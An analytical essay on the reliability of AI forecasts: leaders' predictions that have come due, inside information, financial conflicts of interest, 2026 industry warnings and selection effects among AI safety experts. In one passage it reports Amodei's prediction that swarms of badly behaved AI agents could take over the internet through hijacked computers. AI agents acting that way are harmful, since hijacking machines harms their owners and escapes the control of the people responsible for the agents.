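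Some of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Under LEAP's definition, the system has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half the panel also has to agree that it exists. Altman and Hassabis may have meant something less demanding. Amodei's wording is less precise but sounds about as demanding as LEAP's, so definitions can't explain the whole gap.

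A leader's forecast and a panel's can differ a lot in their details even when they seem to be about the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* quotes Altman as expecting ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon". LEAP asked experts when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion, and the median answer was 2032. Altman's companies would have twice as many people and a tenth of the value, so both forecasts could be right.

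A forecast far from LEAP's median also isn't necessarily wrong, because the median forecast has underestimated the speed of progress on some questions. In 2025, the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier of problems, to reach 75% by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that hardest tier. The model has presumably passed 75% on the easier problems too, about four years earlier than the median expert expected.

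### Three forecasts that have come due

Most of the leaders' forecasts are still open, but three well-known statements have reached their dates.

#### Amodei on AI-written code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026.

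He didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast can't be scored, because nobody measures the share precisely enough. Anthropic's own code is a fairer test for him, since his company would probably be among the first to get there. In October 2025, he said that the 90% forecast had already come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026. "Over 80%" could mean 90%, though a company that had reached 90% would probably have said so. It isn't "essentially all", even two months after the later deadline.

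So Amodei was too early, even about the company he runs. But according to the same Anthropic publication, the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anyone who had expected it to stay there would have been wrong by more than 75 percentage points. Amodei was wrong by at most 20, so his forecast was still a good guide to what was about to happen at Anthropic.

#### Musk on surpassing any single human

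In December 2024, Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely that AI will superset the intelligence of any single human" by the end of 2025. Most readers would take this to mean that he expected it to happen, but read literally, the statement can hardly be wrong, because a rise in probability from 1% to 2% would make it true.

Musk's forecast did not come true in any ordinary sense of the words. A "superset" of someone's intelligence would include everything that person can do. In April 2026, almost four months after the deadline, the longest software tasks that any AI system could complete with 80% reliability were those that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, according to the METR record that the Forecasting Research Institute used. Programmers routinely finish jobs that take weeks. Software is one of AI's strongest subjects, so this test favors the forecast. If Musk meant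 general knowledge or quickness, the forecast had nearly come true when he made it, because AI already outdid most people in those areas.

In the same post he put the probability that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". If he is wrong, the forecast's Brier score will be about 1, the worst possible. Forecasting 90% instead would have worsened his score by only 0.01 if he is right and improved it by 0.19 if he is wrong.

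#### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but whether the system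 qualifies is largely a matter of judgement.

This is the best result of the three, but it is only partly a forecast. OpenAI chose the goal, assigned staff and computing power to it, decided what would count as an intern, and judged the result. A forecaster with that much control should do well. Still, anyone outside OpenAI who took the announcement seriously in 2025 would have had a better idea of what the company would build and claim by the following autumn. OpenAI could make the result of the 2028 goal more convincing by publishing a test in advance and letting someone else run it.

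The three statements had mixed results. Musk's failed, Amodei's came true late and perhaps not completely, and OpenAI's succeeded by its own criteria. Three statements chosen for their fame can't establish how accurate leaders are in general, and leaders have reasons besides informing people to make bold public forecasts. But the two that at least partly came true were both about what the leader's own company would do within about a year.

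### What inside information is worth

Company leaders and their staff see unreleased models and plans for computing power, and they also know which training methods have recently worked or failed. Knowing about a failure can be as useful as knowing about a success, because companies have little reason to announce that a promising idea didn't work.

This advantage ends when the company releases the model or publishes the result. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparations before it released GPT-4. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in six months. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8.

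A simple model shows why a lead like this helps mostly with short-range forecasts. Suppose AI follows a steady trend that everyone knows, plus random surprises that add up month by month. The typical error of a forecast then grows with the square root of the time ahead. Someone who already knows how things will stand in L months has to forecast only the rest of the period, so for a forecast T months ahead

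insider's error / outsider's error = √((T − L) / T)

With a six-month lead, this gives:

| Forecast for | Insider's error is smaller by |
|---|---|
| 9 months ahead | 42% |
| 1 year ahead | 29% |
| 2 years ahead | 13% |
| 5 years ahead | 5% |
| 15 years ahead | 2% |

An insider could be far better than an outsider at predicting next spring's benchmark scores, yet have almost no advantage at predicting whether AGI will arrive by 2040. Inside knowledge could stay useful for longer than the model implies if it concerns an important new method, because the insider may then have reason to expect a faster trend for years, not just a higher starting point. But they would have to judge correctly how much the method will achieve, and researchers have often been wrong about that.

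Any one insider also knows less than the table suggests. A researcher at Anthropic may know very little about OpenAI's next model, and any company can set the record on a benchmark. If the researcher's company has an unreleased model that scores 60%, that score will count toward the public record only if the company releases the model or publishes the score before the deadline. So the researcher has to forecast the company's decisions as well as the technology.

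Those decisions may become harder to predict. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. Those who expected secrecy usually said that a release would help competitors and that companies would rather use scarce computing power for their own research. Those who expected releases mostly pointed out that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. A few thought that secrets would get out anyway as employees change jobs. If companies hold back their best models for longer, L will grow, and outsiders' forecasts about what exists inside the companies will fall further behind. Forecasts about products that people can buy would be less affected.

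Amodei's forecast about code looks like a counterexample. It covered three to six months, the range in which inside information should help most, and he presumably knew what Anthropic was about to release. But the share of code that AI writes also depends on how quickly programmers change their habits and how much they trust the results, and knowing about an unreleased model helps much less in predicting those.

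Nobody appears to have published a scored comparison between employees of frontier companies and equally experienced outsiders. Such a comparison would be hard to run because the people with the most valuable information usually have a duty to keep it secret, as did the XPT participant who knew GPT-4's score. A company could protect its secrets by having employees submit sealed forecasts about public benchmarks and opening them only after the results are out. Comparing these with outsiders' forecasts would show how much inside information improves accuracy.

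## Financial and professional interests behind AI forecasts

Sealed forecasts would also show what company employees privately expect. Their public forecasts may serve other purposes, such as raising money. Forecasters have a conflict of interest when they have a financial or career stake in what they predict or how people receive it. Nearly everyone who knows much about AI has such a stake, so ignoring all of them would mean ignoring most of the knowledge about AI. It is more useful to ask in which direction, and by how much, a forecaster's interests could have changed a forecast.

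### Three ways an interest can bend a forecast

People misreport when they say something they don't believe. For example, a chief executive who privately expects AGI in 2040 might tell investors to expect it in 2030. People can also misreport by sounding calmer than they are. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives play down their fears in the press but express them in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

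Motivated belief is harder to detect, because the forecaster sincerely believes what benefits them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) produced it in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident and assigned one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student privately predicted how much a judge would award, up to $100,000, with a small prize for coming close. When students knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. People at AI companies are usually closer to the first group, because they know where their interests lie long before they see most of the evidence.

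Selective publicity can mislead even if every forecast is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten employees sincerely forecast how long a breakthrough will take, and their answers follow a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of three. The earliest forecast will typically be about 5.4 years. If the company's press office arranges interviews only for that employee, the public will hear a forecast almost five years earlier than the group's average.

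Companies can be selective about test results too. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The version Meta released was substantially different, so anyone who based a forecast on the ranking was using the wrong model's score.

Accuracy prizes discourage misreporting but do much less to reduce motivated belief, as the students' predictions showed. Neither prizes nor honest forecasters can prevent selective publicity. Preventing it requires a public list of forecasts, with forecasters signing up before anyone knows whose predictions will be convenient.

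### How much to discount an interested source

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate the discount:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would make a claim if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the source would make it if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that an AI system will be able to run a small online shop without help by the end of next year. A researcher with no stake in the matter tells you it will happen. You think she would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so you multiply your odds by 4.5. The new odds are 1.125, which is a probability of 53%.

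Now suppose you hear it from an executive whose company sells the system. He would say it 95% of the time if it were true, but also 70% of the time if it were false. The ratio is only 1.36, and your probability rises to 25%. (All these inputs are invented.)

The executive's claim is still weak evidence for what he says. People sometimes believe the opposite of what a source with a stake in the matter says, which makes sense only if the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

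His denial would be much more informative. There is a 5% chance he would say the system won't manage it if it actually will, and a 30% chance if it won't. That ratio of one to six cuts your probability that it will from 20% to 4%. The same denial from the disinterested researcher would cut it to 3%. His statements are therefore far less informative than hers when they suit his interests, but almost as informative when they don't. This is the reasoning behind the rule that statements against interest deserve more trust.

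Hearing the claim from more executives does not help if they would all make it whether or not it were true. Five executives whose errors were unrelated would together give a ratio of about 4.6, slightly more than the one researcher's. But if all five needed to impress the same investors, the other four might add almost nothing to the first.

The example also assumes that the executive knows no more than the researcher. If he has tested the system for months, and would make the claim 99% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, your probability should rise to 38%. Inside knowledge can partly offset the bias from the executive's interest, though an outsider has to guess how much he knows and how biased he is.

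### What each group stands to gain

The table shows the likely effect of each group's stakes on its forecasts, inferred from the group's incentives. Some members of each group will resist those incentives.

| Group | Stake | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and staff | Shares, fundraising, hiring | Faster progress and larger markets, with risks the company can manage |
| Academic researchers | Grants | Good prospects for their own approach |
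| | Standing among colleagues | Away from anything that sounds eccentric |
| Safety organisations | Donations | Serious dangers that are close but still preventable |
| Prominent sceptics | Readers, invitations, a name for seeing through hype | Slower progress and smaller effects |
| Forecasting firms | Clients who pay for human judgement | Slower progress by AI at forecasting |

The financial stakes are largest at the AI companies. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Amodei holds 1.3% of the company, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that he was worth $19.8 billion at the offer price. A 1% change in the share price therefore changes his wealth by roughly $200 million. By comparison, the machine-learning experts who predicted the result of METR's trial with software developers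 could win at most $50 for accuracy.

Ordinary staff also have a lot at stake. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on investors' expectations of AI in the following months.

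Company interests also affect the evidence that other forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues point out that evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes largely from researchers at the leading companies, who have reasons to emphasise the speedup. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the surveys of AI progress, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Outsiders had to take the score partly on trust, though none of this shows that OpenAI misused its access.

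An optimistic forecast may also help bring about what it predicts, because it attracts money and talented people. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the forecast that computer chips would keep improving at a steady rate. Chip companies planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A company leader's forecasts can therefore prove accurate partly because investors believed them.

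Money and professional standing can push academics' forecasts in opposite directions. A professor who wants a grant to improve language models has a reason to call them promising, while one whose competing method lost its funding has a reason to predict that they will soon stall. One academic told Field and colleagues that talk of an intelligence explosion makes people look like crackpots, a risk to reputation that no disclosure form would list.

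Safety organisations need donors to believe both that a danger is serious and that the organisations can reduce it, so their incentive is not simply to predict the worst. Some of their future donors may have made their money from AI. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were exploring philanthropy in July 2026. Donors who own AI shares and fear AI have mixed interests, and the organisations they fund may have them too.

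Critics have already raised concerns about METR's financial ties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article also notes that METR claims to take no money from AI companies. The connection is indirect, and it doesn't show that METR's results have been affected. METR's best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down, an awkward result for both companies selling AI and people who warn that it is improving fast.

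Sceptics' interests get less attention because they usually involve less money. But someone who has gained a large following by debunking AI hype may lose readers by admitting that a company was right. People known for warning about AI face the same problem if progress slows.

#### A forecasting firm on its own competition

Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, has a direct interest in how well AI can forecast. In LEAP's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs both LEAP and ForecastBench, called the superforecasters the most bullish group.

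Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, arguing that many who gave an early date for the milestone also thought it would mean little. It argued that the human score dates from a single round in 2024, that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and that with new AI systems tested every two weeks, one might eventually pass by luck. Anyone can check these arguments, so it hardly matters that they come from a competitor.

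Other claims warrant more skepticism. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Outsiders can't check this claim. The firm had also described the superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on one set of questions, based on error scores of 0.40 and 0.59. That figure is correct, but the firm chose it over a less flattering one that is also correct, which is that the superforecasters' error was 32% smaller.

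The superforecasters' early date seems to go against their financial interest, since they could lose paid work to AI that forecasts better than they do. But they also say the benchmark is flawed, which lets them predict an early date without conceding much about AI's forecasting ability.

### What finance and economics have measured

Stock analysts are a good case for studying the effects of a conflict of interest, because their advice can be checked against share prices fairly soon. Many work for banks that also earn fees from selling companies' shares to the public, and those companies like favourable research.

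Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations by analysts at the bank that had sold the shares with those by analysts at other firms. Over the next year, the shares recommended by the selling bank's analysts did about 18 percentage points worse. The same banks' recommendations did better when another bank had sold the shares, so lack of skill doesn't explain the gap.

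Investors only partly corrected for the bias. Share prices rose by 4.4% when an unconnected analyst recommended a share and by 2.7% when a connected one did. By that measure, investors discounted the connected analysts' advice by about 40%, which was too little given how the shares later performed.

*Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) found that connected analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher growth forecasts than unconnected ones, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. An earnings forecast can be checked as soon as the company reports its earnings, whereas a forecast of long-run growth takes years to check. If AI works the same way, a company leader's forecast for the next few months should be less biased than one about AGI.

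In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) tried to tell misreporting from motivated belief by comparing the same analysts' share recommendations, which small investors follow, with their earnings forecasts, which are meant for professionals. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be too optimistic in both, while one who is misreporting might praise the share in the recommendation but keep the earnings forecast sober. They found a lot of this second pattern, especially where analysts had stronger incentives to distort.

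Forecasters can benefit professionally from bias even when their employers don't ask for it. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 stock analysts from 1983 to 2000. Analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm if they were accurate, but also if they were more optimistic than equally accurate colleagues. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts who covered shares their own employer had underwritten.

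#### Forecasters who gain by standing out

Macroeconomists are tempted instead to make forecasts that stand out, because a firm gets a lot of publicity for being the only one to predict a boom and little for matching everyone else's growth forecast.

Suppose 20 forecasters all expect economic growth of about 2.5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and whoever comes closest will get all the attention. If they all forecast 2.5%, each has a 1 in 20 chance of getting it. A forecaster who says 3.5% instead will be closest whenever growth is above 3%, which has a 31% chance of happening. This makes her about six times as likely to get the attention but doubles her expected squared error, even though her view of the economy hasn't changed. Other forecasters will then move away from 2.5% too, until nobody can gain by moving further.

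*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) built a model like this and compared it with twenty years of American growth forecasts. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly made predictions far from the average. Those whose pay probably depended most on publicity, such as independent forecasting firms, strayed furthest. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that forecasters made more extreme and less accurate predictions as they became older and more established.

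Taking the median forecast can remove much of this kind of error, because some forecasters guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove a bias towards predicting fast progress shared by all forecasters who own stock in AI companies.

#### How far this carries over to AI

The studies show that interests can bias forecasts by professionals who know their subject, that the bias is greatest in forecasts that are hard to check, and that audiences may not discount for it enough. Their measurements can't be used to estimate the size of the bias in AI forecasts, because an 18-point difference in share returns can't be converted into years of error about AGI.

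Analysts also differ from AI leaders in important ways. Researchers can compare forecasts for the same share by connected and unconnected analysts, and soon see the outcome. They know that a bank's interest in selling shares encourages optimistic forecasts, whereas a frightening forecast about AI might hurt or help a company. AI leaders have far more control over what they forecast than an analyst has over a company's sales.

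### Testing the rule on warnings from 2026

In finance, statements against interest have been more reliable. *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) examined recommendations from 1996 to 2003. Following the banks' buy recommendations returned almost eight percentage points a year less than following those of independent firms, which had no shares to sell, but following the banks' hold and sell recommendations returned about 4.5 points a year more.

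Three warnings by people in the AI industry in 2026 also appear to go against the speakers' interests, though some harm those interests much more than others.

#### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatures.

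Employees of AI companies ran little risk by signing the open letter on pacing AI, even if their wealth depended on AI shares. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, not for a slowdown now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Senior executives signed too, and OpenAI itself said that the world may at some point need to pace AI (statement quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

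A company also loses less by slowing down with its competitors than by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may therefore keep racing until the others agree. A company that only wants to look responsible may do the same, so readers can't tell from the letter which companies are sincere.

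The letter is also weak evidence about forecasts because it gives no date or probability that anyone could score, and because its signatories were self-selected. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so 1,324 signatures from several companies do not show what the typical employee expects.

#### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow the pace at which they improve it. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also predicted that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of badly behaved AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

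This could have been expensive because Anthropic was preparing its IPO. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that the banks would lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Amodei's sister and other co-founders had similar stakes and would also have lost billions.

It's unclear whether they lost anything. Some prospective investors had considered $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion a fair value, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026), and the final value of about $1.5 trillion was 17% to 25% lower. But technology shares had also fallen, and the Nasdaq index was down more than 11% since early October. Anthropic also sold its shares for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they rose another 17% on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant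 Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In any case, the size of the risk he took depends on what he expected in September, which can't be inferred from the November price.

Infobae points out that the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Slowing down depended on other companies and governments. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he later wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice if the delay wouldn't have happened anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have.

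His critics think the call served Anthropic's interests all along. They make several separate arguments:

- Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the race he wanted to slow down, though Karpf is willing to grant that the concern may be genuine.
- Large companies can afford regulation better than small ones. The American Conservative argues that the result would be a cartel, and that freely downloadable models might suffer most. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning those, as Willison reports.
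- Voluntary measures might head off stricter laws, a possibility raised by The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*.
- A warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists the view that the essay was a marketing ploy for the IPO as one end of a wide range of readings.

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses his theory to answer President Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. In Stigler's view, they seek rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

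These arguments explain why a leader might call for regulation without being worried. They don't show that he isn't worried or that his forecast is wrong, since a rule that helps Anthropic could also be necessary.

The essay is better read as several claims with different interests behind them. The claim that "AI is improving extremely fast" helps to sell shares in an AI company, so it deserves the usual skepticism. The admission that "We don't fully control it" could frighten customers and invite lawsuits, so it deserves more trust. The proposal that "Everyone should slow down" might help or hurt Anthropic, depending on the rules. Treating the whole essay as a statement against interest would give the claim about speed the extra trust that only the admission about control deserves.

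A company can protect itself by listing dangers in a filing for investors, even dangers it thinks are remote. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic's filing mentioned catastrophic risks from AI and a possible "political backlash" against its safety positions. John Coffee, a securities lawyer quoted by Hindustan Times, says that such disclosures limit a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes.

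#### A researcher who left before his shares vested

Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in all, gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months there. Employees had to stay for six months before they could keep any shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. In his resignation post, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

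He could have kept the first of his shares by waiting two months, so financial gain is a poor explanation for the timing. He still held shares in OpenAI, but a warning about the whole industry was unlikely to raise their price. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although someone who only wanted attention might well have said the opposite.

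Attention can be a reward too. His post received more than 115 million views within days. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that raising alarm about AI has become a way to gain celebrity and political influence, although it mentions that he withdrew from an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Wilcox's *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026) says that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. A sincere person who wanted to be heard might also use such a firm.

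*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. This was an embarrassing thing to say about his current employer, and it supports Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe.

But giving up shares only makes it unlikely that someone is misreporting their beliefs. They could still be sincerely mistaken, and Coxon may have held some of these beliefs before he joined the industry. In the earlier example, removing the executive's interest would raise his likelihood ratio from 1.36 to at most 4.5, unless he also knew more than the researcher. Coxon knows a great deal about training models, but that gives him less of an advantage in forecasting human extinction. The statement "could kill us all" also can't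 be scored for accuracy, because it doesn't include a probability.

Of the three warnings, Coxon's resignation is the strongest evidence of sincerity and the letter is the weakest. The rule works only when the speaker's interest is clear, as it was in the finance studies. With AI, it's safer to apply the rule to individual claims and ask what the speaker has given up.

### What nobody has measured about AI forecasts

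No published study appears to compare the accuracy of AI forecasters with different financial stakes. Sarma and colleagues list shared incentives among the possible causes of correlated errors in the field, but there is no estimate of how large those errors are.

Comparing the accuracy of shareholders' forecasts with everyone else's wouldn't show whether owning shares biases them, because the people with the most shares often have the most inside information. Shareholders might be more accurate despite a bias because they know more, or less accurate just because they are worse at forecasting.

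Researchers could instead follow people whose stake changes while their job stays the same. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, employees could sell another 35% of their holdings after the company reports its 2026 results. If 20 employees answered the same questions before and after selling, and each person's two answers correlated at 0.8, the study could reliably detect a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. News would also change everyone's forecasts in the meantime, so the study would need to compare them with 20 colleagues who kept their shares, which raises the smallest detectable shift to about 0.56 standard deviations. Employees also choose when to sell, and some may sell because they have just become pessimistic about AI.

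Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test of stock analysts would be easier to copy. Researchers could ask company leaders and prominent sceptics for confidential forecasts, with a prize for accuracy, and compare them with what the same people had said in public that month. A large gap would point to misreporting. If the two matched but both proved biased in the direction that served the forecasters' interests, motivated belief would be more likely. To measure selective publicity, researchers would also need a company to show them staff forecasts that never reached the press.

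## Who chooses to work on AI and on AI safety

Even if pay and career incentives never influenced forecasts, people in a field could still have unusual opinions because those who already held such opinions were more likely to join. This selection effect probably matters most in AI safety, since someone who thinks advanced AI is harmless has little reason to spend a career trying to make it safe.

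### How a field's average can rise without anyone changing their mind

Suppose 1,000 graduates estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Of these, 900 say 2% and 100 say 30%, so their average is 4.8%. Then 2% of the unworried graduates and 30% of the worried ones go into AI safety. The field now has 18 unworried and 30 worried members, and its average is

(18 × 2% + 30 × 30%) / 48 = 19.5%

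That is four times the graduates' average, although nobody changed their mind. The median rises even more, from 2% among all the graduates to 30% among those in the field. The 952 graduates who chose other work average 4.1%, so a survey comparing people inside and outside the field would show a large gap.

The same calculation is easier with odds:

odds that a member is worried = odds beforehand × (worried people's entry rate / unworried people's entry rate)

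Here the odds beforehand are 1 to 9 and the ratio of entry rates is 15, so the odds afterward are 5 to 3. The rule also applies to later stages, because people choose whether to stay in the field, join a panel or answer a survey. The table continues the example with invented ratios for those stages.

| Stage | Worried people are more likely to take this step by a factor of | Share worried | Average estimate |
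|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | | 10% | 4.8% |
| Enter AI safety | 15 | 62.5% | 19.5% |
| Stay in it | 1.2 | 67% | 20.7% |
| Join a panel | 1.5 | 75% | 23% |
| Answer the survey | 1.33 | 80% | 24.4% |

Survey researchers usually check for bias only at the last stage of selection, by comparing the people who answered with those who didn't. In this example, most of the selection happens years earlier, so the result would still be 19.5% even if all 48 members of the field answered.

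We can't calculate what share of graduates were worried from the share of the field that is worried unless we know the rates at which worried and unworried graduates joined. If 62.5% of a field is worried and worried graduates were five times as likely as others to join, then 25% of all graduates were worried. If they were 45 times as likely, fewer than 4% were.

### Entering the field and leaving it

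In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of published predictions about human-level AI. AI Impacts later used an updated version of the collection to compare groups of forecasters, and found that AGI researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. Sarma and colleagues cite AI Impacts when they warn that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

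Selection could produce this gap, because few people would devote a career to AGI if they thought it was a century away. But AGI researchers may also have known more about the subject, and the difference in dates fits both explanations.

Selection should be weak when people choose a field for reasons largely unrelated to the forecast. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers presumably choose their subjects mostly out of interest and ability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares its respondents with those in a 2017 survey by Walsh that asked almost the same question. The median date for machines matching people was 2057 for machine-learning researchers, 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. These gaps are small for forecasts about forty years ahead.

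A talk about AI risk attracts a much less typical crowd. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the wording and answer format differed and AI had advanced a lot since 2023. But if the choice to attend one event can select people this strongly, the choice of a career probably can too.

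When people leave a field, the opinions of those who remain could become more extreme or more moderate. A safety specialist who concludes that the danger is small may move to other work, which would make the remaining specialists more worried on average. At an AI company, worried staff may be more likely to leave, as Coxon did. Suppose 20% of a company's staff are worried, and 15% of them leave each year compared with 10% of their colleagues. If the company doesn't replace anyone, the worried share will fall to about 16% after five years.

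Many worried people stay, however. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Someone who thinks the danger is great may want to leave an AI company or stay to make its systems safer. No study appears to have measured which is more common.

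### How organisers choose their experts

A panel's organisers can add to the selection by how they define an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* looked for people with knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing the harms of AI. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria are a sensible way to find people who know about AI's harms, but they might exclude a capable researcher who had decided early on that those harms were minor and worked on something else.

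Of the 826 people in the two groups whose responses the organisers could track, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 of the panel's 272 members came through other channels, so nobody knows how many people ignored an invitation.

The XPT's organisers contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and research labs, and advertised through blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. After reviewing their backgrounds, the organisers chose 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

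This, together with the high dropout rate and the links to Effective Altruism, makes the experts unlikely to be typical of their professions. The 15 general risk specialists gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than the AI experts did. Grace and colleagues report medians of 4.75% and 3%. Selection would produce a difference in this direction, but the group is far too small to be sure of the difference.

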